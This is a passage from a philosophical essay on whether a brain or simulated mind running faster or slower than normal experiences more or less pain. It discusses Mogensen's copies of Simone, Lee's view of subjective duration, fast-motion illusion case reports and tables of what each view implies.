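Shorter frames might capture peaks that longer ones average out. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. Short frames give an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34, while a long frame averages the intensity to 5, giving a badness of 25. Frame length makes no difference if the pain is steady.

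Alternatively, consciousness might consist of brief percepts separated by unnoticed gaps, so that more percepts per second would fill more of the time with pain. If a percept lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap *y*, closing the gaps can multiply the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. With percepts of 30 ms and gaps of 20 ms, the limit is about 1.67. For a pain to become a million times worse this way, percepts would have to fill only a millionth of ordinary waking life. Mogensen points out that, on this explanation, the amount of pain depends on how much clock time it fills.

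Neither explanation supports the principle for a uniformly rescaled mind. When the mind runs ten times as fast (k = 10), the frames are a tenth as long, but the pain also fluctuates ten times as fast, so each frame averages over the same peaks. The gaps between percepts shrink in the same proportion as the percepts, so the pain still fills 60% of the time.

### Seeing the world speed up

People sometimes say that everything around them is happening too fast. White's *The curious case of the fast feelers* discusses 84 case reports of distorted time that Blom and colleagues collected. Events seemed speeded up in 33 of them and slowed down in 16. One stroke patient saw the hospital's physicians moving as if in a film running too fast. In a separate questionnaire, 1.4% of a large sample of schoolchildren said they had experienced a fast-motion illusion.

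White, a psychologist, distinguishes these experiences from the feeling that time itself is rushing or dragging, and from mistaken estimates of duration. He proposes that the brain keeps a record of roughly the last second of perception and labels each item with how long ago it happened. If the labels advance at half the proper rate, an event from 400 ms ago is labeled "200 ms", and a ball that took 400 ms to roll across a table seems to have taken 200 ms. The brain still receives and processes new information at the usual rate.

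A brain running at k = 1/2 with live input would also see physicians hurrying about, but for a different reason.

| | Speed of the brain's processing | How events seem | Clock time per minute of the brain's normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated brain and world, k = 10 | ten times normal | normal | 6 s |
| Simulated brain with live input, k = 1/2 | half normal | twice as fast | 2 min |
| Patient, on White's account | normal | faster than normal | 1 min |

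The last two cases should be easy to tell apart. People stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes per second, so someone whose brain runs at half speed should stop seeing it at about 30, and should take twice as long to react to events. On White's account, the patient should do normally on both tests, apart from any other effects of the illness. His explanation is a conjecture, and he accepts that it would be hard to confirm in patients whose injuries affect many functions. But if he is right, a patient's six-minute headache lasts six minutes both by the clock and by the pace of the patient's own brain, however fast the physicians seem to move. Reports like these are therefore weak evidence about how much experience a uniformly faster brain would have.

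### The same life at several speeds

The best-known argument for the principle concerns copies of one person. Mogensen imagines that probes record all of Simone's brain activity from birth to death, and that engineers later simulate her life several times, once in less than an hour and once over decades. He grants, for the sake of argument, that exactly the same experiences occur in every run. Many people conclude that each life must be equally good or bad for her, as far as her experiences go.

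Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a blog post, gives a short version of this argument. If two experiences are exactly alike for the people who have them, they are equally good or bad in themselves. A critic might answer that a longer pain contains more short pains, but the count depends on the unit. The headache contains 360 pains of one simulated second each at any speed, but only 36 pains of one clock second each at k = 10.

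Mogensen questions whether the experiences are alike. To compare two runs, we have to decide which moments correspond. If we match them by the clock, Simone might be at school in one run when she is retired in the other. Matching them by simulated time makes the runs indistinguishable, but he thinks this assumes that subjective time is what matters, and he acknowledges that matching them by the clock assumes the opposite.

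We could instead count two experiences as indistinguishable if some one-to-one matching of their moments makes them so. He objects by imagining a mind that feels only a constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. In one case the mind exists for one second, and in another it exists for two. Matching each moment *t* of the shorter pain with moment 2*t* of the longer one makes the two indistinguishable, but the longer pain is surely worse.

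This rules out the "any matching" proposal, but a defender of the principle can adopt a stricter matching. Suppose the mind's memory lasts 5 ms. The one-second pain spans 200 memory lengths and the two-second pain spans 400. The longer pain isn't a slowed copy of the shorter one, because in a copy at k = 1/2 the memory would last 10 ms and the pain would still span 200 memory lengths. A matching that preserves the ratios among a mind's own processes therefore pairs Simone's runs but not these two pains. Mogensen could still ask why this matching should decide how bad a pain is, but it doesn't rely on any prior notion of felt duration.

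In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) uses a similar matching to reach a different conclusion. He considers two sessions of equally intense pain, each an hour long by the clock, with the brain running twice as fast during one of them. He thinks common sense favors the session at ordinary speed, as if the other lasted two hours. But he denies that the stream of consciousness has an inner measure that could justify this choice.

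In his view, the stream of consciousness is a series of brief experiences, each of which presents a short stretch of time all at once, and a longer experience has no character beyond theirs. He points out that we can match a steady five-minute pain moment by moment with a steady 15-minute pain. Since he thinks clock duration isn't part of what an experience is like, he concludes that the two pains don't differ intrinsically as experiences. On this view, neither "one minute" nor "ten minutes" is the right answer for the woman at k = 10.

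Lee also cites evidence against a single inner measure. An unexpected sound can seem longer than it is, but a light flickering at the same time doesn't seem to slow down. He argues that this leaves only how long an experience seems when we look back on it. He admits that this fits badly with what people care about, because a drug that made a pain seem short afterwards would hardly make it less bad. He accepts this conclusion anyway because he finds the case for his view of the stream compelling. Someone less sure of that view could reasonably take the conclusion as a reason to reject the view.

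### How much experience, and for whom?

Another defence of the principle starts from the idea that welfare is always good or bad for somebody. On this view, the amount of pain in the world per minute matters less than how much of a person's life the pain takes up. If thirty years of simulated life take five minutes of clock time (a k of about three million), those five minutes contain thirty years of plans, friendships and worries. If you woke up in an arcade and learned that your whole life so far had been a five-minute game of this kind, you would probably not agree that your griefs had amounted to only a few minutes of sadness.

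False memories could produce the same reaction, though. Mogensen notes that one minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes is not as bad as six minutes of pain. The arcade case differs because all the states of the remembered life did occur. Another objection is that a person may be just a series of experiences, in which case measuring how much of the person there is already requires a way to measure how much experience there is.

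Someone might instead deny that the same experience can run at two speeds. If an experience is a series of discrete states and its duration is the number of states, then two identical series have the same duration, just as the sequence of whole numbers from 1 to 100 has no speed. A "faster" version would have to merge some states or leave them out, so it would be a different experience.

This objection depends on which states we count. If we count the simulation's steps of 0.1 ms, the headache has 3.6 million of them at any speed, and its duration matches simulated time. If we count the smallest units of physical time, perhaps 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ s each, the headache takes about 7 × 10⁴⁴ of them at k = 10 and 100 times as many at k = 1/10. We therefore still have to choose between simulated time and clock time.

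### Present at every speed, but not in equal amounts

The test for whether there is any experience can differ from the measure of how much there is. Mogensen grants that Simone has the same experiences in every run, and so accepts for the sake of argument that speed makes no difference to whether she is conscious. But he uses clock time to measure how much her pains and pleasures contribute to her welfare, with a clock that travels with the person to avoid the problem of time dilation. These positions are consistent, just as a melody played at half speed is the same melody but takes twice as long.

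The table shows what several combinations imply for the headache. Its entries for the clock reading assume a process that normally takes 200 ms and must last at least 100 ms.

| What decides whether she is conscious | What measures the amount | Pain at k = 10 | Pain at k = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal ratios | simulated time | 6 min | 6 min |
| Internal ratios | clock time | 36 s | 1 h |
| Internal ratios | nothing (Lee's view) | no definite amount | no definite amount |
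| Clock time | clock time | none | 1 h |

If the clock requirement were that the process last between 100 and 300 ms, there would be no pain at k = 1/10 either, because the process would take 2 s.

Someone who prefers the coupling reading could measure the pain against events around her. In a simulated world, the headache would always last as long as two three-minute songs. If engineers connected her to live microphones at k = 10, it would last only a fifth of one song. A strict coupling theorist would then say that she is no longer conscious, while the weaker version implies that she is in pain for less time. It is hard to believe that switching from simulated to live sound could shorten her headache, particularly when no music is playing.

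A supporter of the second row has to explain why clock time matters to the amount of pain but not to whether there is any. The example of the constant pain that lasts two seconds instead of one gives weak support, because the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so the longer pain lasts twice as long both by the clock and relative to the mind's own processes.

The second row also assumes that experience continues during the waits in a slow simulation. As with Buonomano's slowed computer, longer gaps between ticks don't slow the switching. If pain occurs only while the circuits are switching, it takes up the same total clock time at k = 1/10 as at k = 10. Mogensen concedes in a note that a view on which experience has gaps might undermine the assumption that Simone's experiences take up different amounts of clock time.
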